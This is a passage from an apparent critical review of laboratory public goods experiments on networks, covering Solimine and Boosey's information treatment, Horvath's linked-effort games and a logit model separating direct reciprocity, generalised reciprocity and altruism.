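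Experimenters also decide whether a player makes one contribution that all her recipients share or a separate one for each. *Voluntary Cooperation in Local Public Goods Provision* (Angelovski, Di Cagno and colleagues, 2015) uses separate contributions on a network that players cannot change.

The last choice is how contributions affect each other. In a linear game such as the VCM, they add up, and what others give doesn't change a player's return on her own token. If each further unit of the good is worth less than the one before, contributions are strategic substitutes, and a player has less reason to produce when her neighbours produce more. If a neighbour's effort makes her own more productive, contributions are strategic complements, and she has more reason to make an effort when her neighbours do.

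Solimine and Boosey describe contributions in their game as perfect substitutes because a given benefit is worth the same whoever provides it. However, the contributions are not strategic substitutes, because one player's contribution does not weaken another's incentive to give.

The following table compares the main designs, including a second experiment with Horvath's game, *The impact of social status on the formation of collaborative ties* (Horvath and Jia, 2024).

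| Experiment | Who makes a link | What it carries | When | Cost of a link | How contributions combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solimine and Boosey | The giver | The giver's contribution | With contributions | Grows with the contribution | They add up |
| van Leeuwen and colleagues | The user | Access to the good; a bonus for the producer | With contributions | Fixed fee | Substitutes |
| Horvath | Either player | Both players' effort | With effort | Fixed fee | Complements |
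| Horvath and Jia | Either player | Both players' effort; a bonus in some groups | With effort | Fixed fee | Complements |
| Currarini and colleagues | Both players | Private information | Before acting | None | Three versions |
| Angelovski and colleagues | The experimenter | A separate contribution each way | Before the game | None | They add up |

### Separate contributions to each neighbour

Angelovski and colleagues placed 280 people in rings of eight. Each played one public goods game with her left neighbour and another with her right. She had nine tokens for each game and could not move them between games, so a selfish player would treat the games as unrelated. Players saw only their own neighbours' contributions. Each ring lasted 8 or 16 rounds, and players learned which only after round eight.

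The four versions differed in the MPCR:

| MPCR on the left and right | People | Average contribution to each game | Gave nothing on either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 48 | 2.59 | 24% |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 96 | 2.99 | 29% |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 96 | 3.48 | 15% |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 40 | 3.87 | 17% |

People contributed more when the returns were 0.6 and 0.8 than when both were 0.7, although the average return was the same. The more productive game seems to have raised contributions to the less productive one, which were 0.65 tokens higher than in rings where both returns were 0.6. Contributions to the more productive game were only 0.15 tokens lower than in rings where both returns were 0.8.

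These differences are uncertain, because only six rings had 0.6 on both sides and only five had 0.8. When Angelovski and colleagues compared ring averages, they found no significant differences between the versions. Their significant results come from treating pairs or individuals as independent, even though people in the same ring influence each other.

*Does Heterogeneity Spoil the Basket?* (Angelovski, Di Cagno and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up, put two disadvantaged players in each of 34 new rings. In half of the rings, these two had returns of 0.4 and 0.6 instead of the normal 0.6 and 0.8. In the other half, they had the normal returns but never learned what their neighbours contributed or what they themselves earned. Average contributions were 2.86 with the less productive players and 2.75 with the uninformed ones, compared with 3.48 in the earlier rings without disadvantaged players.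 First-round contributions were similar, so the gap developed during play.

The less productive players gave little, 2.22 tokens on average. Their direct neighbours gave 2.77, and players further away gave 3.38, close to the level in the earlier rings. The uninformed players gave 3.01, more than the others in their rings. Their direct neighbours appear to have taken advantage of them, and even players further away gave only 2.74.

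Players who can give separately to each neighbour may still not decide each contribution independently. A player who cuts her contribution to a free rider may also give less to her other neighbours.

### Efforts that reinforce each other

In Horvath's game, a player chooses an effort xᵢ between 0 and 20 and earns

πᵢ = 10xᵢ − 2xᵢ² + λxᵢ × (the sum of her neighbours' efforts) − κ × (the number of links she started)

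Here κ is the fee for a link, and λ determines how strongly efforts reinforce each other. A selfish player's best effort is 2.5 plus λ/4 times her neighbours' total effort. If λ is 0.4 and everyone has d neighbours, equilibrium effort is 2.5/(1 − 0.1d). This is 2.5 in an empty network, 4.17 in a complete network of five people and 12.5 in a complete network of nine. Unlike in the VCM, selfish players make an effort and may pay for links, although their effort is still lower than would be best for the group.

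The fee determines whether a group can get stuck without links. In an empty network of five, a player who links to one other person and raises her own effort to 2.75 gains 2.6 points before the fee, so linking is worthwhile at a fee of 1 but not at 3.9. In the complete network, where everyone's effort is higher, losing a link would reduce her earnings by 6.6 points, so she would keep it at either fee. The complete network is therefore the only equilibrium with the low fee. With the high fee, the empty network and a star are also equilibria, though players earn more in the complete network.

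Horvath recruited 420 people online for 30 rounds in fixed groups of five or nine. After each round, everyone saw the whole network and each person's effort. In two of the nine-person versions, Horvath set λ to 0.25 so that the possible equilibria would match those in the smaller groups. The results for the last ten rounds were:

| Group size, λ and fee | Links formed | Average effort | Equilibrium effort on the network formed | Average payoff | Equilibrium payoff in the complete network |
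|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0.4, 1 | 84% | 4.47 | 3.80 | 21.5 | 32.7 |
| 5, 0.4, 3.9 | 80% | 4.60 | 3.73 | 17.4 | 26.9 |
| 9, 0.25, 1 | 69% | 5.06 | 3.89 | 22.0 | 46.0 |
| 9, 0.25, 2.5 | 60% | 4.75 | 3.65 | 13.4 | 40.0 |
| 9, 0.4, 1 | 79% | 7.84 | 7.40 | 104.6 | 308.5 |

In every version except the last, effort was significantly higher than the equilibrium level for the network people formed. Yet payoffs were only 34 to 66% of those in the complete-network equilibrium. The lower fee did not significantly increase the number of links in groups of either size. Groups of five formed the complete network in about a quarter of the last ten rounds with the low fee and a fifth with the high fee, and groups of nine never did.

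The extra effort may not reflect cooperation. In the four versions where effort was above equilibrium, it started high and fell slowly, while in the fifth it started below equilibrium and rose. Horvath found that people moved towards their best reply but also partly repeated their previous effort, which would make them slow to reach equilibrium from either side.

Horvath attributes the low payoffs mainly to missing links, and this explanation fits the last version well. With about a fifth of the links missing, equilibrium effort drops from 12.5 to 7.4, and the lower effort makes the remaining links less valuable. If everyone had made the average effort on networks with the average number of links, and only one player had paid for each link, each player would have earned about 107 points, close to the actual 105.

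The explanation is less convincing for the groups of five with the low fee. The same calculation, which is not Horvath's, gives earnings of 29.8 points, but these groups earned only 21.5. Missing links, net of the gain from extra effort, explain only about 3 of the 11 points by which they fell short of equilibrium. Double payments for links could explain at most another 1.7. Most of the rest probably comes from uneven effort, which lowers earnings because the cost of effort rises with its square.

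Of the links that players in groups of five did not form, 99% would have been profitable with the low fee and 73% with the high fee. One possible reason is that players didn't understand what a link was worth. Horvath tested this in an additional version with groups of nine by showing players how many points each possible link would earn. Players had 5.60 neighbours on average with this information and 5.54 without it.

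Horvath's preferred explanation is that people judged potential partners by comparing them with the rest of the group. The odds of starting a link were 28% higher if the other person's effort ranked in the top half of the group, even after accounting for the amount of that effort. This would explain why cheaper links and better information made little difference, since someone near the bottom of a hard-working group can be a profitable partner and still be overlooked.

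### Rewards for being popular or ranking high

Horvath and Jia tested whether competing for status would lead people to work harder and form more links. Their laboratory experiment had 200 participants in groups of five for 40 rounds, with the same payoffs as Horvath's five-person version with the high fee. Some groups received a bonus of 6 points for each incoming link, some saw how everyone's payoff ranked in the group, and some had both. Neither change affects the equilibrium for selfish players in a single round. These are the averages for the last ten rounds:

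| | Links formed, out of 10 | Effort | Payoff without bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.25 | 4.49 | 21.0 |
| Bonus | 7.77 | 5.56 | 21.4 |
| Ranking | 6.74 | 3.60 | 17.8 |
| Both | 7.41 | 3.81 | 17.3 |

The bonus significantly increased effort, and the ranking significantly reduced it, even when players also received the bonus. Links and payoffs without bonuses did not differ significantly, although ten groups per condition may be too few to detect moderate effects.

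The share of links that both players paid for was larger with the bonus. The second payment adds nothing to the benefit from effort, but it gives the other player 6 points and costs the payer 3.9. It is therefore a gift, much like sharing in the generalised VCM, and two players who exchange such gifts gain 2.1 points each. The additional fees may have offset the gains from higher effort, which would explain why payoffs excluding the bonuses hardly changed.

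The ranking reduced effort because people near the bottom could move up by working less. Most players were doing more than was best for themselves, so cutting back raised their own payoff and lowered their neighbours'. Others then dropped in the ranking and cut back in turn.

Horvath and Jia contrast their results with those of van Leeuwen and colleagues, who found that bonuses for incoming links led to efficient provision and star networks. The results may differ because a star only requires everyone to link to one popular producer, whereas the efficient network in Horvath's game also includes links between the least popular players.

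*Team production in endogenous networks* also describes groups that chose links badly. In this laboratory experiment, Brown (2024) varied the costs and benefits of forming teams, whose members could make each other more productive. Contributions were generally close to predictions, but groups earned less than half of the possible total on average, largely because they formed the wrong teams. Horvath's groups of five with the low fee earned an even smaller share of their maximum, 36%. But that maximum requires everyone to make an effort of 12.5, so much of their shortfall comes from effort as well as links.

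### Too few links or too many

People do not always form too few links. Currarini and colleagues asked players in groups of four to guess a number equal to 5 plus the sum of four clues, each either +1 or −1. Each player received one clue and also saw the clues of the players she was linked to. In one part of the experiment, players could change their links before receiving the clues. Players earned more the closer their guess was to the number. In one version they also earned more for being close to the others' average guess, and in another for being far from it. In a third, the others' guesses did not affect their earnings.

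In equilibrium, everyone should share clues with everyone when players want to act alike or when others' actions don't matter, and people largely did this. When players want to act differently, a clue that many others see is less useful, because those others will move in the same direction. A player should then, in theory, share only with people who have fewer links than she does, but people usually formed or kept links even when this was against their interest. More risk-averse people did so more often, perhaps because seeing others' clues made their actions easier to predict. This oversharing may help the group, since the sparse networks predicted by theory are inefficient.

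Players in a public goods game can also form too many links. *Endogenous network formation in local public goods* (2025) covers a game in which players differ in their production costs and in how much they value the good. Players often produced more and formed denser networks than theory predicts, which sometimes reduced efficiency.

Both results come from games in which theory predicts incomplete networks. Horvath's benchmark equilibrium, however, has every possible link, so people could only fall short of it. The type of interaction alone does not explain the difference, because Currarini and colleagues' participants formed nearly all the links when they wanted to act alike. Their links were free, while Horvath's cost points. But reducing the fee had no significant effect in Horvath's experiment, so people may react more to whether there is a fee at all than to its size.

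## An experiment on seeing who shares with you

A player in the generalised VCM may want to reward the people who share with her, but she can direct her tokens to them only if she knows who they are. Solimine and Boosey tested how much this knowledge matters by keeping the payoffs the same and varying only what players could see.

### The two conditions

The participants were 184 undergraduates at Florida State University, in 46 groups of four that stayed together for the whole experiment. In each round, a player put any whole number of her 20 tokens into a shared account and clicked on the people who would benefit. Eighty tokens were worth a dollar, so the 20 tokens were worth 25 cents.

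Every group first played 15 rounds without names. After each round, a player saw her own decisions, what her shared tokens had earned for her and her recipients, and her total earnings. From these she could work out how much the others had sent her in total, but not who had sent it. Participants knew that a second part would follow, but not what it would involve.

The second part also lasted 15 rounds. The experimenters reshuffled the letters that identified the players in every session. In three sessions, with 18 groups, nothing else changed. In the other five, with 28 groups, players now saw how much they had received from each of the other three in every round of the second part so far.

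The first condition rules out direct reciprocity, or giving to the particular people who gave to you, because players don't know whom to repay. Suppose a player wants to repay someone who gave her 16 tokens. If she shares all 20 of her tokens with one person picked at random, she pays 4 tokens and has a one in three chance of sending 16 to her benefactor, so on average she pays 0.75 tokens for each token she returns. If she shares with all three others, her benefactor certainly gets something, but she pays 12 tokens to return 8, or 1.5 each. If she knew who her benefactor was, she would pay 4 to return 16, or 0.25 each.

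She could try to work out who shared with her by changing her recipients and watching her total, but the other three are changing their decisions at the same time. She can still easily give more to anyone after a good round. So without names, sharing can come from altruism or from this generalised reciprocity, but hardly from repaying individuals.

Even in the informed groups, players couldn't see how much someone had shared in total or with whom else. A player who received 8 tokens from someone couldn't tell whether that person had shared 10 tokens with her alone, 15 with two people or all 20 with everyone. If she received nothing, the other player might have been free riding or sharing generously with somebody else.

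### How much more people shared

Solimine and Boosey estimated the effects from 1,380 observations, one for each group in each of the 30 rounds. They rescaled each player's contribution to a scale from 0 to 1, so a group's total runs from 0 to 4. An effect of 0.783 on that total is 0.196 of an endowment per player, or 3.9 tokens. If 0.783 were an average per player, it would mean almost 16 extra tokens each, in groups whose average contribution never rose above about 12. The number of links is also a group total.

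| Outcome | Effect of information (standard error) | In plainer units |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 0.783 (0.090) | 3.9 more tokens per player |
| Links | 1.668 (0.252) | 0.42 more recipients per player |
| Efficient structure | 0.375 (0.059) | 37.5 percentage points more often |
| Cost of sharing | 0.353 (0.045) | 1.8 more tokens per player |
| Centralisation | −0.124 (0.017) | Lower, on a scale from 0.25 to 1 |

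All five effects are large compared with their standard errors, but modest in money. Each shared token produces a net gain of 0.6 tokens for the group, so sharing 3.9 more tokens raised a player's average earnings by about 2.3 tokens, or 3 cents, a round. Full cooperation would have raised earnings by 12 tokens a round compared with no sharing.

The effect looks bigger in relative terms because people shared little without names. Solimine and Boosey's poster, *Strategic Formation of Cooperative Networks*, gives preliminary results from 34 groups and reports that information more than doubled the gains from sharing. That claim rests on the estimate that adjusts for lasting differences between groups, an increase of 0.166 on a level of 0.151. Without that adjustment, the increase is 0.093, or about 62%.

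A group has an "efficient structure" if none of its players are isolated, however little its members contribute. For example, a group in which four players each shared a single token with one other person would qualify.

The cost of sharing is a player's contribution minus the return she gets from it. Players in informed groups shared 3.9 tokens more at an additional cost of 1.8 tokens, or 0.45 per additional token shared. That is close to the cost of sharing a token with two people (0.47) and more than twice the cost of sharing it with one (0.2). If people had used the names only to form exclusive pairs, the extra sharing should have cost less.

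Centralisation here measures how concentrated contributions are among the players, not the shape of the network. Solimine and Boosey square each player's share of the group's total contributions and add up the four squares. The result is 0.25 if all four contribute equally, 0.5 if two contribute equally and two free ride, and 1 if one person contributes everything. A drop of 0.124 from 0.5 gives 0.376, which is equivalent to about 2.7 equal contributors. So the additional tokens did not all come from people who were already the main contributors.

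This index is undefined for a round in which nobody contributes, and only 18 of the 1,380 observations are missing for that reason. The outcome that theory predicts for selfish players therefore occurred about 1% of the time, even though most rounds were played without names.

### The decline continued

Information did not stop contributions from falling. The next table gives the estimated change per round, converted to the same units.

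| | Without names | With names | Is the difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution per player | −0.16 tokens | −0.11 tokens | No |
| Recipients per player | −0.006 | −0.022 | Yes |
| Efficient structure | −1.1 points | −2.5 points | Yes |
| Cost per player | −0.05 tokens | −0.05 tokens | No |
| Reciprocity | −0.0007 | +0.0014 | Yes |
| Centralisation | +0.006 | +0.004 | No (p = 0.112) |

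With names, contributions started the second part higher and then fell at a similar rate to those without names, while links and efficient structure fell faster. The effect on links therefore depends on the round, but Solimine and Boosey do not state where their count of rounds begins. If it begins with the first round of the experiment, the estimated effect would turn negative by round 26, which hardly fits their conclusion that information raised the number of links. If it begins with the second part, names added 0.42 recipients per player at first and about 0.19 in the last round, and the advantage in efficient structure shrank from 37.5 percentage points to about 17.

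The pause between the parts is also a problem. Everyone stopped, heard new instructions and began again, and people often contribute more after such a restart even if nothing else has changed. In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, contributions in three control treatments rose again when a second block of rounds began. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* describes a similar pattern in groups with repeated loan cycles. Their financial contribution rate fell by 0.64% per round on average within a cycle and rose by 4.24% when the next one started, even in groups that stayed together.

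The 18 groups that never got names had the same pause, so subtracting their change between the two parts from the informed groups' change would remove any rebound common to both. But the main regression fits one straight trend to all the rounds without names and has no separate term for the second part. A straight line can't fit a jump between the parts, so part of the informed groups' rebound counts as an effect of information.

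The design lets us calculate how much this matters, though the calculation is not Solimine and Boosey's. If every group rebounded by the same amount and then declined at its earlier rate, the average effect over the second part would include about 37% of the rebound. A rebound of 3 tokens per player would add 1.1 tokens to the estimate. The rebound would have to be more than 10 tokens per player to produce all 3.9 tokens, which is very unlikely in groups that never averaged much above 12. Names almost certainly raised contributions, but perhaps by less than the estimate.

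The finding that links fall faster with names is less robust. The trend without names covers a decline, a rebound and another decline, so it looks flatter than either decline alone, while the trend with names covers only one decline. A rebound of about 0.4 recipients per player would be enough to produce the whole difference between the two trends, even if links fell at the same rate in both conditions.

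### What counts as reciprocity

For each pair of players, Solimine and Boosey multiply what the first sends to the second by what the second sends back in the same round. Their measure of reciprocity is the sum

R = Σ aᵢⱼ aⱼᵢ m(dᵢ)cᵢ m(dⱼ)cⱼ

over all ordered pairs of different players, where aᵢⱼ is 1 if i shares with j and 0 otherwise. If either player sends nothing, the product is zero.

A one-way ring therefore scores zero, although everyone in it earns 32 tokens if all contribute fully. Favours returned a round late also score zero unless the first person is still giving. For example, if everyone in a ring shares with whoever shared with her in the previous round, the ring reverses direction every round. The score stays at zero even though every player repays a favour each round.

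The reported levels are hard to reconcile with the formula. If contributions are measured from 0 to 1, two pairs who share everything would score 2.56, a complete network would score 1.92, and a single pair sharing 10 tokens each would score 0.32. Yet the group averages that Solimine and Boosey plot stay below about 0.08, and their estimated effect of names is 0.0252 (standard error 0.0048).

The later reciprocity figures may be averages over the six pairs in a group instead of sums. In the poster, Solimine and Boosey measure reciprocity in tokens and report effects of 61 and 71, depending on whether they allow for differences between groups. Dividing by 400 (20 tokens times 20 tokens) converts these to the later scale, giving 0.15 and 0.18, six or seven times the later estimate. Dividing again by six, to average over the pairs, gives 0.025 and 0.030, which are close to the later estimate.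 This is a guess, because the poster covers fewer groups, but it is safer to compare reciprocity between conditions than to compare its level with the formula.

Even that comparison needs care, because the measure grows with the square of contributions. If everyone contributes twice as much to the same people, the score quadruples. In the poster's unadjusted estimates, reciprocity was 40 without names and 101 with them, about 2.5 times as high. The gains from sharing, which are proportional to contributions in this game, were 1.6 times as high with names. Since 1.6 squared is about 2.6, larger contributions could explain roughly the whole increase in reciprocity, even if the pattern of links did not change.

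They can't explain the trend. With names, reciprocity rose from round to round while contributions fell, so a growing proportion of what people gave must have gone to people who were giving back at the time. A rebound after the pause would not have created this result either, because it would have made the trend without names look too favourable and a relative improvement in the informed groups harder to find. So the rising trend is better evidence of direct reciprocity than the difference in levels.

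### Did players drop people who gave nothing back?

Solimine and Boosey infer that players in the informed groups gradually dropped links that the other person did not return. They consider this the main reason the cost of sharing fell over time in those groups.

A player who contributes 20 tokens to two people gives each of them 10.67. If she drops one who never gives anything back, the other gets 16, which is half as much again, although she contributes no more than before. Her own cost falls from 9.33 to 4. If her remaining partner has also been sharing with a second person and drops that person, the product of what the two partners send each other becomes 2.25 times as large, so reciprocity can rise while the number of links and the players' costs fall.

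However, some people seem to have stopped sharing altogether. The number of isolated players also grew during the second part, and Solimine and Boosey note that the lost links did not all come from highly connected players. They estimate that an informed group lost about 1.3 links between its first and last round with names, and that its chance of having no isolated players fell by about 35 percentage points. If each group that lost its efficient structure did so because one player dropped her last recipient, that alone removed 0.35 links per group on average, over a quarter of the total loss.

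A player may well drop her last recipient because he gave nothing back, which would still be pruning. But she may also have learned that sharing loses money, or want to keep her tokens because the game is nearly over. Group averages can't distinguish these motives. A more direct test would check, separately for each condition, whether players were more likely to drop unreturned links than returned ones from one round to the next.

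Under pure congestion, going from two recipients to one doesn't change the group's earnings, but going from one to none reduces them by up to 12 tokens a round. Players who drop recipients carefully can therefore make their partnerships more rewarding without making the group poorer, as long as everyone keeps at least one partner. Players who share with someone other than the person who shares with them are most at risk of being left without a partner, even though they contribute as much to the group's earnings as anyone in a pair.

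### Several changes at once

The informed groups learned who had given to them and how much each person had given, and Solimine and Boosey did not test the two separately. A player who knew only the names could repay everyone who had shared with her, but she couldn't tell someone who sent a fraction of a token from someone who sent 16. If she also knew the amounts, she could favour generous partners and respond when one of them gave less.

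In the second part, names also gave players a reason to share first and hope for a return, because recipients would see who had shared with them. This motive differs from repaying people who have already given. The first round of the second part could help to separate the two, since the letters had just changed and nobody had yet seen what anyone else had sent. Any extra sharing in that round, compared with the groups that restarted without names, must have come from what players expected the names to do. Solimine and Boosey describe the effect as immediate but give no separate estimate for that round.

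An experimenter could also let only some players see who shared with them. A player who can't see who gave to her, but knows that her recipients can see what she gives, has a reason to build a reputation but can't return favours to specific people. A player who can see who gave to her, but knows that her recipients can't see what she gives, can return favours but has little to gain from giving first.

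Every informed group had already played 15 rounds without names before seeing them, and it is unclear how this affected the results. People who had watched sharing decline may have welcomed a way to find reliable partners, or they may have already learned to keep their tokens. Testing groups with names from the start would show which effect matters more, and removing names halfway would show whether partnerships survive without them. All groups in a session also received the same condition, so anything unusual about one of the eight sessions affected several groups at once.

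The largest gap is that the experiment did not test the effect of letting players choose their links. Every player could choose her recipients, so the results only show how information affects people who already have that freedom. In the groups without names, sharing declined even though players could change their links in every round. Solimine and Boosey take this as evidence that a changeable network is not enough to sustain sharing. But those players could not tell who was sharing with them, so they had little opportunity to choose their links well.

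The experiment could also have required everyone to share with everyone, as in the standard game, with and without names. If names had raised contributions just as much there, the effect would have had little to do with choosing recipients. A smaller increase would be harder to interpret, because sharing is also more expensive in the complete network. Players with one assigned partner each would be a closer comparison for the informed groups. They would also know who was giving to them and could share at the same cost of 0.2 per token, but could not leave a partner who gave nothing back.

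## Estimating direct reciprocity, generalised reciprocity and altruism

Group averages can't show whether a player who drops someone from her list of recipients is punishing him or just saving money. To separate such motives, Solimine and Boosey fitted a model to the individual choices in their experiment. The model gives one weight to the cost of sharing, another to direct reciprocity and a third to generalised reciprocity. They searched for the weights that made the players' choices most likely.

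### From choices to motives

The model begins with how attractive each option is to a player:

Uᵢ = −θ₁ (1 − m(dᵢ)) cᵢ + βᵢ + εᵢ

The first term is the money she gives up by sharing, multiplied by a weight θ₁. The second, βᵢ, contains her social motives. The last, εᵢ, is random and covers everything the experimenters can't observe, including moods and mistakes. The equation leaves out what the others send her because her choice can't change it in the same round.

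Solimine and Boosey assume that the random component follows an extreme value distribution and is independent between options and rounds. This gives the logit formula, a standard model of choice. If V is an option's attractiveness without the random component, then

probability of an option = e^V ÷ (the sum of e^V over all her options)

An option whose V is 1 higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, so people usually choose attractive options but sometimes choose poor ones. The weights are measured relative to the random component, so a large weight can mean that people care a lot about that factor or that their choices involve little randomness.

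An option here is a contribution together with a list of recipients. With 21 possible contributions and seven lists that name somebody, plus the option of naming nobody, a player has 148 options. (Solimine and Boosey simplify by treating the contribution as a continuous number between 0 and 1, where 1 is the whole endowment.)

Because players choose simultaneously, the model assumes that they respond to the previous round. Given that round, the four players' choices are independent, so the probability of a group's decisions is the product of four individual probabilities. Solimine and Boosey multiply these group probabilities over all rounds and groups to get the likelihood, which they then maximise.

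### Why small groups are easier to study

Most research on network formation uses a single large network observed once, such as the friendships in a school. Mele (2010) showed in *A Structural Model of Segregation in Social Networks* that one such observation can be enough to estimate people's preferences. *A Structural Model of Dense Network Formation* (Mele, 2017) develops a later version of this approach, in which players meet one at a time at random and update their links without looking ahead. Under certain assumptions, the process settles into a stable probability distribution over networks, called an exponential random graph model. The researcher treats the observed network as a draw from that distribution.

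Estimation is difficult because the probability of one network depends on a sum over every network that could have formed. Badev calculates that in his model, which also includes each person's decision whether to smoke, this sum has 2⁵⁵ terms, or about 36 quadrillion, for a group of ten. Researchers therefore use simulation, which can be extremely slow, or shortcuts such as the one in *Approximate Variational Estimation for a Model of Network Formation* (2017).

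Mele proved that if links only make other links more attractive, a large network from this model looks just like one in which links form independently. Even with more computing power, we then couldn't tell from the data whether people value having their links returned, for example, or just like having links. *Network Data* (2019) concludes that major problems of identification, estimation and inference remain for such models.

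Repeated observations of small groups avoid much of this difficulty. If ten players each decide whether to form each of nine possible links and whether to contribute, Solimine and Boosey count about 1.27 × 10³⁰ joint outcomes, compared with 1,024 options for one player considered alone. Repeated observations also show who gave first, whereas a mutual link in a single snapshot could be a returned favour or a coincidence.

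The computing problem is manageable in groups of four. Solimine and Boosey's earlier poster used the exponential random graph approach and noted that the full sum is feasible for groups this small. The more important benefit of the newer method is that it needs fewer assumptions. It does not require the network to have settled or players to move one at a time, and in the experiment they moved simultaneously. With simultaneous moves, the network may never settle. For example, if two players each copy what the other did last round, and only one of them shared at the start, they will take turns sharing forever.

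### The reciprocity terms

Let sᵢⱼ be what player i sends to j in this round, and rᵢⱼ what she received from j in the last one. Both are fractions of an endowment, so 16 tokens count as 0.8. T is 1 if players can see who shared with them and 0 if they can't. The two terms are then

direct reciprocity = (θ₅T ÷ 3) × the sum of sᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ over the three others

generalised reciprocity = ((θ₃ + θ₄T) ÷ 9) × (everything i sends) × (everything i received)

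The direct reciprocity term is high when a player gives to the same people who gave to her. The generalised reciprocity term does not depend on who gave or who receives. Solimine and Boosey divide the first term by 3 because there are three possible partners, and the second by 9 because there are nine combinations of a giver and a recipient.

The model also includes habit. It makes an option less attractive the more it differs from the player's last contribution and list. These are the estimates:

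| Term | Estimate | Bootstrap p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of sharing (θ₁) | 9.355 | 0.000 |
| Change in cost weight with names (θ₂) | 2.629 | 0.214 |
| Generalised reciprocity (θ₃) | 7.011 | 0.005 |
| Change in generalised reciprocity with names (θ₄) | −9.177 | 0.038 |
| Direct reciprocity with names (θ₅) | 26.155 | 0.000 |
| Squared change in contribution (θ₆) | −5.082 | 0.000 |
| Each changed link (θ₇) | −0.542 | 0.000 |

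Solimine and Boosey conclude that generalised reciprocity drives some of the sharing when players don't know who gave to them. They argue that when players do know, they become less altruistic and replace generalised reciprocity with direct reciprocity.

### The pull of one returned gift

For a single returned gift, direct reciprocity is about 11 times as strong as generalised reciprocity without names (26.155/3 = 8.72 compared with 7.011/9 = 0.78). The ratio of the raw coefficients is only about 3.7 because it ignores the different divisors.

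Suppose someone gave a player 16 tokens in the last round by sharing everything with her alone, and nobody else gave her anything. She considers doing the same for him. Leaving out habit, the table shows how each motive changes the attractiveness of this option compared with contributing nothing. Solimine and Boosey did not make these calculations or the others below that apply the coefficients to particular situations.

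| | Without names | With names |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | −1.87 | −2.40 |
| Generalised reciprocity | +0.50 | −0.15 |
| Direct reciprocity | Not estimated | +5.58 |
| Total | −1.37 | +3.03 |
| Likelihood relative to contributing nothing | 0.25 | 21 |

With names, returning the gift in full is about 21 times as likely as giving nothing, but without names it is only a quarter as likely as giving nothing. Returning a gift to one person becomes more attractive than keeping the tokens once that person has sent about 7 tokens. A player who contributes everything and shares it with all three others sends each of them 8, just above that threshold.

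Habit slows the response. If the player contributed nothing in the last round, a jump to 20 tokens carries a habit penalty of 5.08, which outweighs the attraction. Assuming she names her benefactor, her most likely contribution is about 6 tokens. She would need about four rounds to reach 20, even if he kept sending her 16.

The estimates also imply a preference for small partnerships. If all four players shared everything with everyone in the last round, the total for repeating this is −3.35 before adding the effect of habit. The total for sharing everything with only one of the others is +0.16. Players with these preferences would therefore tend to shorten their lists, as participants in the informed groups did.

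Without names, generalised reciprocity is never strong enough to outweigh the cost of sharing. A player would have to receive about 60 tokens in a round, but the three others can send her at most 48. Apart from habit, sharing in these groups therefore depends on the random component. By the printed formula, players who responded only to cost, with no reciprocity or habit, would still name somebody 69% of the time and share about 4 tokens on average. The model does not distinguish between kindness and mistakes as the source of that sharing.

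### Did people become less altruistic?

The evidence for a fall in altruism is weak because it depends on the 2.629 increase in the weight on costs, which has a p-value of 0.214. To calculate the p-values, Solimine and Boosey resampled whole groups from their data 1,000 times, re-estimated the model each time, and counted how often a coefficient had the opposite sign. In more than a fifth of the samples, therefore, the estimated effect of seeing names was to make people less sensitive to cost.

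This method counts errors in only one direction. A conventional two-sided p-value would be roughly twice as large, at about 0.43 for the change in cost weight and about 0.08 for the change in generalised reciprocity. The latter would miss the usual 5% threshold. The asymptotic standard errors printed beside the estimates make the evidence look much stronger, with the change in cost weight almost 12 standard errors from zero. Solimine and Boosey rightly prefer the bootstrap, because 46 groups are too few to rely on large-sample formulas.

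The formula for this term also contains what looks like a misprint. It multiplies θ₂ by what the player receives from others, but the table of estimates labels the same coefficient as a change in the weight on contribution costs. The paper can't have estimated the formula as written, because money that a player receives whatever she does adds equally to the utility of every option. It therefore cancels out of the logit probabilities, and its weight can't be estimated from any data. The label fits the paper's interpretation, and the calculations above follow it.

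Even a precise estimate of the cost weight would be a poor measure of altruism. An altruist who values other people's tokens at half of her own would share everything with exactly one person. No cost weight can describe her, because a positive weight implies that she prefers to keep everything and a negative weight implies that she prefers to share with all three others, the most expensive option. A better test would include what the others gain from her contribution as a separate term.

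Experience could also affect the cost weight. Every round with names came in the second half of the experiment, while 690 of the 960 group-rounds without names came in the first half. The model has no term for time, so if people pay more attention to costs as they learn the game, this would look like a loss of altruism caused by names.

### Did direct reciprocity replace the generalised kind?

With names, the weight on generalised reciprocity is 7.011 − 9.177 = −2.166. Solimine and Boosey call this sum significantly negative, but they report no test of it. The p-value of 0.038 is for the change of −9.177, which can be significant even if the sum is not significantly below zero.

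The generalised weight also measures slightly different things with and without names. Multiplying everything a player sends by everything she received gives nine products, three of which pair what she sends to someone with what she received from that same person. Without names, the generalised weight covers all nine. With names, the direct term captures the additional effect of those three, so the generalised weight mostly reflects whether receiving from one person makes a player give to somebody else. Its fall therefore doesn't mean that people respond less to receiving. For a gift returned to its giver, the combined weight rises from 0.78 to 8.48.

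When Solimine and Boosey added personality measures to the model, the weight on generalised reciprocity fell by 13.033 (p = 0.002) to −3.648. This is stronger evidence of a decline, but they again report no test of the resulting weight.

Part of the original estimate of 7.011 might not reflect reciprocity. Contributions fell over time in most groups, so players who had recently received less also gave less, even if neither caused the other. The habit terms reduce this problem by accounting for a player's own last contribution. Lasting differences between players could also matter. The *Supplement to "A Structural Model of Dense Network Formation"* (Mele, 2017) shows how to give each player their own tendency to form links, though this takes much more computation for large networks.

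### How strong is the evidence for direct reciprocity?

The direct reciprocity term is much more robust. None of the resampling results cast doubt on its sign, and adding personality measures to the model barely changes it (25.039). The model also allowed for other explanations. If names had made people more generous towards everyone, the cost weight could have fallen or generalised reciprocity could have risen. Instead, the cost weight rose and generalised reciprocity fell, so direct reciprocity accounts for more than the whole increase in sharing.

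Solimine and Boosey estimated direct reciprocity only in the groups with names. In the groups without names, they set it to zero, reasonably, because players didn't know whom to repay. Estimating it there anyway would have been a useful check. If two habitual givers happen to choose each other for several rounds, the data look like reciprocity even if neither knows it. An estimate near zero in the groups without names would show that such coincidences don't matter much.

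The first round with names also needs separate treatment, because nobody could yet repay a particular person. But the printed likelihood covers every round from the second to the last, including this one. If Solimine and Boosey did include it in the estimation, they probably underestimated direct reciprocity slightly.

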